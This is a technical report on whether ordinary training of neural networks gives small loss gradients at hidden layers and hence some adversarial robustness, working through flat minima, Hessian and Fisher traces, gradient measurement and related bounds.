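# Small loss gradients at hidden layers and adversarial robustness without adversarial training

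## What is claimed and what the terms mean

A neural network has implicit adversarial robustness when ordinary training makes its loss insensitive to small changes in the features that its layers pass to one another. A change to a picture that no person would notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. The standard defence is to train the network on pictures altered in this way, which takes a lot of computation. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) coined the term "implicit adversarial robustness" in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, where they argued that ordinary training already gives a network some similar protection at its inner layers.

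The argument starts from the fact that each layer of a deep network takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training adjusts the weights (the network's tunable numbers) in every layer at once, in steps that are partly random because each uses only a small batch of the data. Because the earlier weights change between steps, the same photograph shown twice during training reaches a middle layer as two slightly different sets of features. For the loss to fall and stay low, the deeper layers need weights that work for all of these variants. They therefore come to tolerate small changes to their inputs, even without training on adversarial examples.

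Peng and colleagues also give a version for a trained network. It assumes that the loss is low at the final weights and at all nearby weights. If only the early layers' weights change slightly, the deeper layers receive altered features while their own weights stay the same. The loss stays low by assumption, so the deeper layers must be insensitive to the alteration.

The paper uses robustness as a step towards explaining activation sparsity, the observation that most neurons in a layer output zero for any given input. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reworking by largely the same group, bases the explanation on "augmented flatness", a weighted sum of flatness measures, and connects that quantity to robustness against noise in the hidden features, which is a weaker property than adversarial robustness.

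### Features and gradients

In this report, x^0 is the input (for a picture, the list of its pixel values), and x^l is the vector that layer l passes to the next layer, called a hidden feature. A Transformer has one such vector for each token, that is, each patch of a picture or piece of a text. The last layer turns the features it receives into a probability for each possible label, and the loss L scores these probabilities. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

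The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden feature, ∂L/∂x^l, has one entry for each number in the feature, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Adding a small vector d to the feature changes the loss by roughly the inner product of d and the gradient. Among all vectors d of length ρ, the one that raises the loss most points along the gradient, and it raises the loss by about ρ‖∂L/∂x^l‖. Under this approximation, if the gradient has length 0.1, a shift of length 0.05 raises the loss by at most 0.005. Peng and colleagues measure robustness on each example by the squared length of the gradient, which they use "for mathematical convenience". Their theory bounds the average of this quantity over the data, E‖∂L/∂x^l‖², which is the feature-gradient norm.

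### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, only one of which the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described such perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given a picture x and a wrong label, they looked for the shortest vector r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value of x + r within its legal range. An approximate search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

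Which change is shortest depends on the norm used to measure it. Szegedy and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Much of the later work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. A common limit is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this lets an attacker move every value by up to 8 levels. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A robustness figure means little without the norm and the size limit.

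The direction of a perturbation matters at least as much as its size. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to zero using perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network. Random noise has less effect because a random shift in n dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so its typical effect on the loss is about √n times smaller than the worst-case effect. For a feature with 768 entries, a common width for a mid-sized Transformer, that factor is about 28.

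This gap is a problem for the intuitive form of the claim. The shifts that training produces in the features are partly random and not chosen to do harm, so a network could tolerate them and still have a fairly large gradient. However, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite work finding that the noise of stochastic training tends to line up with the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Measurements would be needed to show how far this closes the gap.

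A classifier is robust if no perturbation up to some size harms it. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions of robustness, which differ in what counts as harm. Under the classical definition, a classifier is δ-robust at an input if no change of ℓ2 length δ or less alters its prediction. Under the loss-based definition, a network is (δ, ε)-robust at an example if no such change raises the loss by more than ε. The loss-based definition can count a drop in confidence as harm even when the predicted label stays the same, which the classical definition cannot. It also suits analysis with gradients, since the loss has a useful derivative and the prediction, which jumps from one label to another, does not.

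### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the fragility of neural networks mainly to their linear behaviour. In a roughly linear function of thousands of inputs, tiny changes to each input that all push the same way add up to a large change in the output. This explanation also yields an attack that takes little computation, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They trained networks against this attack by mixing examples of this kind into the training data.

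This is adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, call the de facto standard for obtaining robust models. The usual modern form makes its examples by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps up the loss and, after each one, brings the change to the picture back within the permitted size. Every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, which is why the training takes so much computation. *Fast adversarial training based on implicit sharpness aware regularization*, a July 2026 journal article, presents a method that trains nearly three times faster than PGD-based ones. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*,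 describe as inevitable. The robustness may not carry over to new data either. Stutz and colleagues describe "robust overfitting", in which the loss on adversarial examples keeps falling for the training pictures but eventually rises for the test pictures.

Earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues deliberately did something close to what Peng and colleagues' 2023 paper says ordinary training does by accident. To improve accuracy on ordinary images, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples for each layer's output and used it to train the layers above. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. Their first impression was that perturbing the higher layers helped much more than perturbing the input or the lower layers.

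### Flat and sharp minima

Training looks for weights that minimize the loss. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they barely raise it. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, measures this. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace, tr(H), is their sum. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight at a minimum raises the loss by about σ²tr(H)/2 on average, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. Since no curvature is negative at a minimum, a small trace also rules out strong curvature in any single direction.

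A known defect of the raw trace is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing any prediction. In a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), this happens when one doubles the weights going into a layer and halves those coming out. Relative flatness corrects this by combining the Hessian of one layer with the size of that layer's weights.

Walter and colleagues show how flatness in the weights relates to changes in the input for a linear model, whose output is wx. Changing the input from x to x + δx gives w(x + δx), which equals (w + wδ)x, the output of a model with slightly different weights on the original input. If the loss is flat in the weights, this change of input cannot raise the loss much. With many nonlinear layers, the identity no longer holds for the network as a whole, so one has to work layer by layer.

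### Four links from training to robust inputs

Spelled out in full, the route from ordinary training to a network that resists attack has four links:

1. Ordinary training finds flat minima.
2. Flat minima have small feature gradients.
3. Small feature gradients mean robust features, so that no small change to a hidden feature raises the loss by much.
4. Robust features mean robust inputs.

Peng and colleagues take the flatness of trained networks from earlier work and argue that it leads to small gradients. The step from small gradients to robust features is built into their choice of measure. They do not claim the last step, but anyone who plans to rely on a network under attack needs it to hold. Any of the four steps can fail even if the others hold.

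Two mechanisms support the idea that training finds flat minima. First, the randomness of the steps tends to push the weights out of narrow valleys, and does so faster under plain stochastic gradient descent than under adaptive methods such as Adam. Second, the step size limits how sharp a valley the descent can settle in. In a valley of curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the descent settles only if λ is below 2/η. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) surveys results on "minima stability" that extend this reasoning to networks. Testing the idea requires tracking the trace itself through training in networks of realistic size and comparing it across batch sizes, step sizes and optimisers, rather than relying on good test accuracy.

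Peng and colleagues offer a theorem that flat minima have small feature gradients, but real networks may not meet its conditions. One obstacle, which they acknowledge, is that changes to the early weights move the features only in certain directions. In a convolutional network, a kernel of about 4 × 4 weights produces a large map of features, whose entries must all shift together. They rate the problem as extremely severe there, moderate in Transformers, where tens of tokens share the same weights, and smallest in plain fully connected networks. Flatness does not directly limit feature changes that no change of weights can produce, and an attacker can use those changes. To get around this, Peng and colleagues add a trainable vector to the features, which most networks in use do not have. Measuring the trace and the feature gradients on the same unmodified networks would show whether the two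 are correlated without this addition.

Small gradients do not guarantee robust features, for two reasons. A gradient describes the loss at a point, and the loss may curve upwards a short distance away. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) derives a guaranteed radius for the features entering the last layer, and the formula includes a bound on the curvature as well as the length of the gradient. An average can also hide large gradients on a few examples. A feature-gradient norm of 0.01 can mean that every example has a gradient of length 0.1, or that one example in a hundred has a gradient of length 1 and the rest have zero gradient. Proofs like Opazo's would establish robustness where they apply. Elsewhere, one can attack the hidden features directly by searching for a small change to x^l that raises the loss, using a method that does not rely on these gradients.

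The layers between the input and a hidden feature may magnify a change to the input. Their Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which they can magnify it. If the constant is 100, a guarantee that holds for feature changes up to length 1 covers input changes only up to length 0.01. Opazo needs a bound on this constant to carry a result from features back to pictures, and so do Walter and colleagues. The account based on shifting features does not help with this step, because the input is the only vector in the network that no earlier weights disturb. Peng and colleagues concede that the correlated shifts in their account cannot cover explicit attacks. Evidence on whether robustness carries over from features to pictures has to come from bounds on the early layers, or from attacks on the pictures at a stated norm and size. A successful attack on the pictures shows that some step in the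 argument fails, but a second attack, on the features, is needed to find out which.

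## Measuring how sensitive the loss is at a hidden layer

Computing the feature-gradient norm at layer l, E‖∂L/∂x^l‖², takes one forward and one backward pass per example. The forward pass computes the loss, and the backward pass computes its gradient with respect to x^l. The norm is the sum of the squared entries of this gradient, averaged over the examples.

The squaring has to come before the averaging because gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The average squared length is 1, but the average gradient is (0, 0). Such cancellation is normal in trained networks. Many layers end by adding a bias, a trainable vector that is the same for every example, so a small change to the bias shifts every example's feature equally. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the bias is therefore the average feature gradient, which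 is zero at a minimum of the training loss. Averaging first would give a value near zero on the training data for any well-trained network of this kind, whether or not it is robust.

The right order is easy to implement in software. Automatic differentiation normally returns weight gradients summed over a batch, as *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) demonstrates on a small regression. Feature gradients stay separate because each example has its own features. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, points out that a single backward pass on the summed loss yields the gradients at every layer's pre-activations (the values that enter the activation functions), with one row per example. The same pass gives the rows for x^l. Running the examples one at a time gives the same gradients but is much slower because it doesn't process them in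 parallel.

Two settings can make this measurement wrong. Many training scripts average the loss over the batch instead of summing it, which divides every row of the gradient by the batch size. With 256 examples in a batch, the squared lengths of the rows are 65,536 times too small. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, also makes each example's loss depend on the other examples unless it uses its fixed, test-time statistics.

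For a Transformer, Peng and colleagues add up the squared lengths of the gradients at all the tokens. Adding the gradient vectors instead would again let them cancel. The sum of squared lengths tends to grow with the number of tokens, so comparing networks requires equal token counts or an average per token.

### The gradient at the input of a block

Peng and colleagues also write the squared gradient length in terms of the weights of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The block multiplies its input x by a weight matrix K, adds a bias b, applies an activation function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each row of K belongs to one neuron.

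Let η be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations Kx + b. Each entry of η is the product of two derivatives, that of the loss with respect to the neuron's output and that of the neuron's activation function. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation has a zero entry, because its activation function is flat there. Raising x_j by a small amount raises pre-activation i by K_ij times that amount. Adding up the effects over all neurons gives ∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i K_ij η_i, or ∂L/∂x = Kᵀη. The squared length is then

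‖∂L/∂x‖² = (Kᵀη)ᵀ(Kᵀη) = ηᵀKKᵀη.

For example, suppose a block has two inputs and three neurons, where K has rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and η = (0.2, 0, −0.1). The gradient is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 2) − 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.1, −0.1), and its squared length is 0.02.

The squared length of the gradient is small here for two reasons. First, the second neuron has the longest row of K but contributes nothing, because its entry of η is zero. If that entry were 0.2, the gradient would be (0.1, 0.3) and its squared length would be 0.10, five times as large. Second, the other two neurons partly cancel. Separately they would contribute 0.04 and 0.02, but their rows have a positive inner product and their entries of η have opposite signs, which subtracts 0.04 and leaves 0.02.

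So the size of K or η alone does not determine the size of their product. In this example, the squared length of η is 0.05, and four fifths of that comes from its component along (2, 1, −2), a direction in which no change of x can move the pre-activations. Wide blocks have many such directions. A mid-sized Transformer, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons per block, has at least 2,304 independent ones in each block. Peng and colleagues' experiments track the size of KKᵀ and the gradients at the neurons' outputs, mostly on training batches. These measurements help explain why the feature gradient might be small, but they do not establish that it is.

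The formula covers only the path through the block. Most modern networks also have a residual connection, which carries the feature around the block and adds it to the block's output, and this path also contributes to the gradient. For the full feature x^l, it is safer to compute the gradient with automatic differentiation and use the formula to interpret the result.

### Worst-case and random perturbations

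If g is the gradient of the loss at a hidden feature, the worst perturbation of length r raises the loss by r‖g‖, to first order. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding result for other norms. If an attacker can change every entry of the feature by up to r, the worst-case rise is r times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For g = (0.1, −0.1) and r = 0.05, the loss rises by about 0.007 under the length limit and by 0.01 under the per-entry limit.

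A short calculation explains why a random perturbation changes the loss much less than the worst one. A random perturbation can be written as ru, where u has length 1 and a uniformly random direction, and it changes the loss by r times the inner product of g and u. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, while products of different entries average zero. The squared change in the loss therefore averages r²‖g‖²/d, which makes a typical change about r‖g‖/√d. The √d accounts for the factor of 28 at d = 768. For example, at this d, if g has length 0.5 and r is 1, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.5, while a random one typically changes it by 0.018 and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

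To first order, the increases and decreases in loss caused by small random noise cancel, so the average change in loss reflects curvature rather than the gradient. The gradient's squared length can still be estimated by averaging the squared change in loss and multiplying by d/r², where d is the layer's dimension and r is the length of the noise vector, provided r is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. Peng and colleagues use the same squared change to analyse noise in the weights.

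A similar gap appears in the size of perturbation that changes the predicted label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for a linear classifier, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes curves little. If an attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is √(d/m), so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a harmful perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. On four image classifiers, the average measured ratio was within 10% of this prediction for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions.

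The layers above a hidden feature form a classifier that takes the feature as input. If they keep their prediction under random shifts of length up to 10 in a 768-dimensional feature, the shortest harmful shift may still have a length of only about 0.36. Tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of attack, and noise tolerance can grow just because the dimension does. In a linear example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the shortest harmful shift has length 0.1 for any number of inputs, while the noise tolerance grows with the number of inputs. With 2,500 inputs, the noise tolerance is at least 15 times the length of the shortest harmful shift.

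Random directions may even understate the effect of changes that are not attacks. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, from layer 3 of the language model GPT-2 onwards, the loss was significantly more sensitive along the difference between two real hidden features than along random directions. A noise test should therefore include such differences as well as random directions.

### What to differentiate, and where

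The flatness argument bounds the gradient of the loss, which also suits the loss-based definition of robustness. But this gradient does not indicate how far the prediction is from changing, and it can be tiny just because the network is very confident. The alternative is to differentiate the class scores, which the last layer converts into probabilities. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) divides the margin between two class scores by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the feature. If the margin is 4 and its gradient has length 2, the nearest change of label is at a distance of about 2. This is also a first-order estimate and guarantees nothing, but it concerns the change of label that an attacker wants.

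Some authors differentiate the probabilities instead. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) do this at the input in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, and their measure has the advantage of needing no labels. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) warns that such derivatives become very small when a network confidently picks the wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient avoids this problem because the loss still changes steeply with the scores when the network is confidently wrong. Together, the loss gradient and the margin-based distance are more useful for judging robustness than derivatives of the probabilities.

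Peng and colleagues' theory concerns the training loss, so it should be tested on training examples. Someone who will use the network on new data needs held-out examples, because the results can differ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average norm of the gradient at the input fell on the training data as training went on but rose on the test data. They did not measure hidden layers, but their result is reason enough not to rely on training batches there either. Misclassified test examples should be included in the average or reported separately beside it, because dropping them removes cases where the loss may be steep.

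A measurement at one layer doesn't represent the whole network. Jiang and colleagues used margins to predict the gap between training and test accuracy, and found that they needed more than one layer, and that the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers were enough. A network with 85.1% test accuracy had larger margins at the hidden layers than one with 55.2%, but slightly smaller margins at the input. The study concerned accuracy on ordinary data, but layers could differ in the same way for robustness to attacks. Because early layers can magnify changes to the input, a measurement used to assess robustness to attacks should include those layers and the input.

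Like the raw Hessian trace, raw gradients can change when the weights are rescaled, even if every prediction stays the same. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the features between them ten times larger and their gradients ten times smaller, so the squared feature-gradient norm falls by a factor of 100. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing their distances by the spread of the features, which is the square root of the summed variances of the entries. The equivalent correction for gradients is to multiply the squared feature-gradient norm by the summed variance, which gives a product that doesn't change under such rescaling.

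Work on language models scales perturbations in a similar way. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) sets the length of its perturbations as a multiple of the typical feature length at each layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that two features at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 are 81.59 apart on average. A shift of length 1 is a little over 1% of that distance, so a raw gradient that looks large may be harmless on that scale. Raw values are still needed to check a theorem stated in raw units. They are also easier to compare right after layer normalisation, which gives every feature vector about the same length if the normalisation's own scaling factors are fixed at 1. Scaling by feature size does not correct for larger class scores, which change the loss gradient without changing any decision.

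The last choice is between the mean and the worst example. The theory bounds the mean, and experiments suggest that the mean is informative. Across convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with penalties or adversarial examples of varying strength, the average length of the input gradient almost determined how often a small attack changed the prediction. Most of these networks were trained to have small gradients, so the relation may not hold for standard training. The mean also limits how many examples can have large gradients. If the feature-gradient norm is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a gradient of length 0.5 or more.

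An attacker who can choose which example to attack will look for the ones with the largest gradients. However, the largest gradient in a sample is an unstable statistic, and it usually rises with the number of examples tested. Jiang and colleagues similarly object to using only the smallest margin, and summarise the whole distribution by its quartiles and outer limits. For gradients, reporting the mean, the 99th percentile and the maximum over a stated number of examples would show whether a few examples are fragile despite a low average.

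## How a flat minimum limits gradients at hidden layers

In a linear model, a small change to the weights can have the same effect as a small change to the input, so a flat minimum limits how much small input changes affect the loss. Three derivations extend this idea to deep networks, each under different assumptions.

### From curvature to weight gradients

Peng and colleagues start by relating the Hessian trace to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (their Lemma 4). If p is the probability of the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p, and its gradient with respect to the weights θ is ∇L = −∇p/p. Differentiating again gives two terms, (∇p)(∇p)ᵀ/p² and −∇²p/p, and the trace of the first is ‖∇L‖². Averaging over the training examples gives an exact identity:

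tr(H) = E‖∇L‖² − E[tr(∇²p)/p].

Peng and colleagues drop the last term for a "well learned" model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match the label frequencies in the training data. For each input, averaging tr(∇²p)/p over the possible labels in proportion to their probabilities cancels the p in the denominator and leaves the sum of tr(∇²p) over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so tr(H) ≈ E‖∇L‖².

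The approximation fails for logistic regression with one well-fitted training example. The model separates two classes with a single score, w·x. Suppose ‖x‖ = 1 and the model assigns probability p = 0.99 to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p)x, and its squared length is 0.01² = 0.0001. The Hessian is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and its trace is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The squared gradient is below the trace, as a bound requires, but it is 99 times smaller. The ratio grows as the fit improves. At p = 0.999, both numbers are closer to zero, but the trace is 999 times the squared gradient.

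The mismatch arises because the squared gradient uses only the training label. The Fisher information matrix instead averages (∇L)(∇L)ᵀ over labels drawn from the model's predictions, and in logistic regression it equals the Hessian. In the example, the model gives the other label a probability of 1%, and the squared gradient for that label would be 0.99² = 0.9801. The Fisher trace is therefore 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, and almost all of it comes from a label that never occurs in the data.

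Many machine-learning papers use the training labels instead and call the result the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the two matrices agree at a minimum only if the model can represent the true label probabilities and has seen enough data for its capacity. Large networks that fit their training set almost perfectly don't meet the second condition. Their gradients on individual examples are close to zero at a minimum, but the Hessian generally is not. To test the approximation on a real network, one can draw one label per example from the model's predictions, which Kunstner and colleagues note gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

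The Fisher trace usually overestimates the mean squared weight gradient, which is the safe direction for an upper bound. For one example, the trace is the sum over labels of the model's probability for each label times the squared norm of the weight gradient of the loss for that label. No term is negative, so the correct label's term, p‖∇L‖², cannot exceed the total, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. If p is at least 0.5 on every training example, the mean squared weight gradient is at most twice the Fisher trace averaged over those examples.

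The next step is to relate the Fisher trace to the Hessian trace. In a network made only of linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, the two are equal wherever the derivatives exist, because each class score is a linear function of any single weight as long as no neuron switches on or off. In other networks they can differ, but Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the two matrices by the model's errors on the training examples, so the gap is small when the model fits those examples well.

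Badly fitted examples can reverse the inequality. At p = 0.1 in the logistic model, the squared gradient is 0.81 and the trace is 0.09. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) compared the matrices in logistic regression and small networks, shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute everything exactly. The Fisher and the Hessian soon became nearly equal. The empirical Fisher, which is built from the actual labels, pointed in almost the same directions but was larger, whereas in the example with p = 0.99 it was smaller. Misfitted examples could explain this. Thomas and colleagues also found that the true and empirical Fisher could differ greatly on the training set even when the training loss was low, and they point out that one badly predicted sample can dramatically change their bound on the difference. Anyone relying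 on the trace as a ceiling should therefore first check the lowest values of p in the training set as well as the average loss.

### A bias that has the same gradient as the feature

To get from weight gradients to feature gradients, Peng and colleagues add a trainable vector d, which they call a zeroth bias, to the feature x before the block does anything else with it, so the block computes MLP(x + d). Since x and d enter only through their sum, ∂L/∂d = ∂L/∂x on every example.

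The squared length of the full weight gradient is a sum over all the weights, and the entries of d are among them. It is therefore at least ‖∂L/∂x‖² (Lemma 5). Each block has its own d, so the contributions of the blocks add up. Combined with the approximation for the trace, this gives the main result, Theorem 2, shown here without its other terms:

tr(H) ≳ Σ_l E‖∂L/∂x^l‖².

The sign ≳ means "at least, up to the approximation error". If a network has 12 such blocks and a trace of 6, its feature-gradient norms average at most 0.5 per block, although a single block could contribute all 6. The omitted terms come from the blocks' ordinary weight matrices, and Peng and colleagues use these terms to explain activation sparsity.

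An ordinary block has no d, so the feature-gradient term disappears from the theorem. Inserting d = 0 into a finished network does not change its predictions, and Peng and colleagues suggest doing so before fine-tuning. But this does not extend the theorem's conclusion to the original training. The enlarged trace includes the curvature of the loss with respect to d, which equals the average curvature with respect to the feature. The original training did not include d, so a preference for flat minima could not act on that curvature directly.

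Many networks, however, already contain a substitute for the zeroth bias. A block of the kind Peng and colleagues study ends by computing Vα + b, where α holds the neurons' outputs, V is the second weight matrix and b is an ordinary bias. If this output goes straight to the next layer or joins a residual connection, b is simply added to the new feature x^l. So ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂x^l on every example, and the output bias can replace the zeroth bias in a network whose features are single vectors. With residual connections, the output bias's gradient covers every path from x^l to the loss, while the zeroth bias's gradient misses the path around the next block because that bias sits inside it.

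The bias gradient can only partly substitute for the feature gradient if an activation function comes after the bias, as in x^l = σ(Wx^{l−1} + b). The bias gradient is then the feature gradient multiplied, entry by entry, by the slope of σ, which is zero for every ReLU neuron that is off. If the feature gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and only the second neuron is off, the bias gradient is (0.3, 0), which accounts for only 0.09 of the feature gradient's squared length of 0.25. The missing part matters for an attack on the features themselves, but less for a very small change to the image, which cannot switch on a neuron well below its threshold.

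### What weight sharing leaves out

A Transformer adds the same output bias b to every token, so the gradient for b is the sum of the tokens' gradients, Σ_t g_t. The bias therefore limits only the squared length of the sum, ‖Σ_t g_t‖², while the feature-gradient norm adds up the squared lengths, Σ_t‖g_t‖². If two tokens have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), these cancel in the gradient for b. An attacker can still raise the loss by increasing the first entry of the first token and decreasing that of the second, but no change to b has the same effect. The zeroth bias avoids this problem because Peng and colleagues give every token its own bias vector.

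Counting dimensions gives an idea of how much of the gradient at a hidden layer a shared bias can hide. In a vision Transformer that cuts a picture into 196 patches with 768 entries each, a hidden feature has 150,528 numbers, but a shared bias can move them in only 768 independent directions.

Convolutional networks, where Peng and colleagues consider the problem most severe, use the same weights at every position in the picture. For example, a first layer for CIFAR-10 might use kernels of 3 × 3 pixels. Each kernel has 27 weights for the three colours, plus a bias, and produces a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 values. For a given picture, changing these 28 parameters can shift the map in at most 28 independent directions before the activation function. The flatness of that layer does not show that feature changes in the other 996 directions are harmless, although they may be.

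Token gradients that cancel in the gradient for the bias may not cancel in the gradients for the weight matrices, because the matrices multiply a different vector at each token. The gradient for V is Σ_t g_tα_tᵀ, where α_t holds the neurons' outputs at token t. If the same two tokens with opposite gradients have outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), their contributions fall in different columns of the matrix and cannot cancel. The squared length of the gradient for V is then 2, the same as the sum of the tokens' squared gradients. If both outputs are (1, 0), the contributions cancel completely.

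In general, the squared length of the gradient for V is at least λ Σ_t‖g_t‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the vectors α_t. When two tokens have nearly identical outputs, λ is nearly zero and the bound barely limits Σ_t‖g_t‖². Peng and colleagues use such inequalities for Transformers and acknowledge that the result may be loose. They also show that adding independent noise to the weights for each token would remove the cancellation, but ordinary training doesn't do this.

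### Ma and Ying's inequality

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, do without a bias altogether. They consider a network with a single output f, whose first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁. Let v be the gradient of f with respect to the product W₁x. The gradient with respect to the matrix is vxᵀ, which has length ‖v‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀv, which has length at most ‖W₁‖‖v‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖v‖ gives

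‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_{W₁}f‖.

They combine this with two assumptions, a squared loss and an interpolating solution, which is one that matches every training target exactly. The Hessian of ½(f − y)² with respect to the weights is (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ + (f − y)∇²f, and the second term is zero when f = y. The trace then equals the average of ‖∇f‖² with no approximation, which leads to the bound

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖²/min‖x‖²) tr(H),

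where the minimum is over the training inputs. For example, if ‖W₁‖ is 2, the shortest input has length 10 and the trace is 50, the squared input gradient averages at most 2.

This bounds the gradient of the output. The gradient of the loss would not measure robustness here, because at an interpolating solution it equals (f − y)∇ₓf, which is zero however steep f is. The network is still fragile if f is steep, because moving the input a distance ρ along ∇ₓf changes f by about ρ‖∇ₓf‖ and raises the loss by half the square of that change.

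Ma and Ying point out that features in intermediate layers are also multiplied by the next layer's weights. Replacing x with x^l, W₁ with the next weight matrix W, and f with the cross-entropy loss gives ‖∂L/∂x^l‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x^l‖) ‖∂L/∂W‖. For a well-fitted network with single-vector features, flatness therefore limits the feature-gradient norm without any zeroth bias, though the bound on the squared norm includes the factor ‖W‖²/‖x^l‖². This factor can be small. For example, layer normalisation with its scaling factors fixed at 1 makes ‖x^l‖² equal to the number of entries, so with 768 entries and a matrix that stretches vectors at most tenfold, the factor is 100/768, or about 0.13. In a residual network, this inequality too covers only the path through the block.

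*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) extends the inequality to use the weights of all layers. It bounds the squared input gradient of the class scores by their squared weight gradient, divided by a sum with one term per layer. A layer's term is large when the features entering it have a large norm, its weights don't stretch vectors much, and the layers before it don't amplify changes to the input much.

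Ma and Ying include convolutional networks and Transformers among the networks with the required structure. But the formula vxᵀ holds only if every entry of the matrix can change independently. With shared weights, the gradient is a sum over positions, and the cancellation described above can break the inequality. Their experiments suggest that this need not happen in practice. Solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, both in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and in a convolutional network, VGG-11, trained on CIFAR-10.

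An experiment in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* deliberately changed the flatness, so its evidence is more than a correlation. Training penalized the squared gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights, and a stronger penalty led to smaller gradients of the class scores with respect to the input. Both papers measured gradients at the input, so they support the extension to hidden layers only indirectly.

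### Feature robustness and relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, include the size of the weights in the measure of flatness itself. They split a network at a layer with weight matrix w, so that it first computes features φ(x) and then an output g(wφ(x)). For any square matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ.

Adding Aφ(x) to the features thus has the same effect as adding wA to the weights, so a single change of weights reproduces a different shift Aφ(x) for every example. Walter and colleagues' identity for a linear model is the simplest case.

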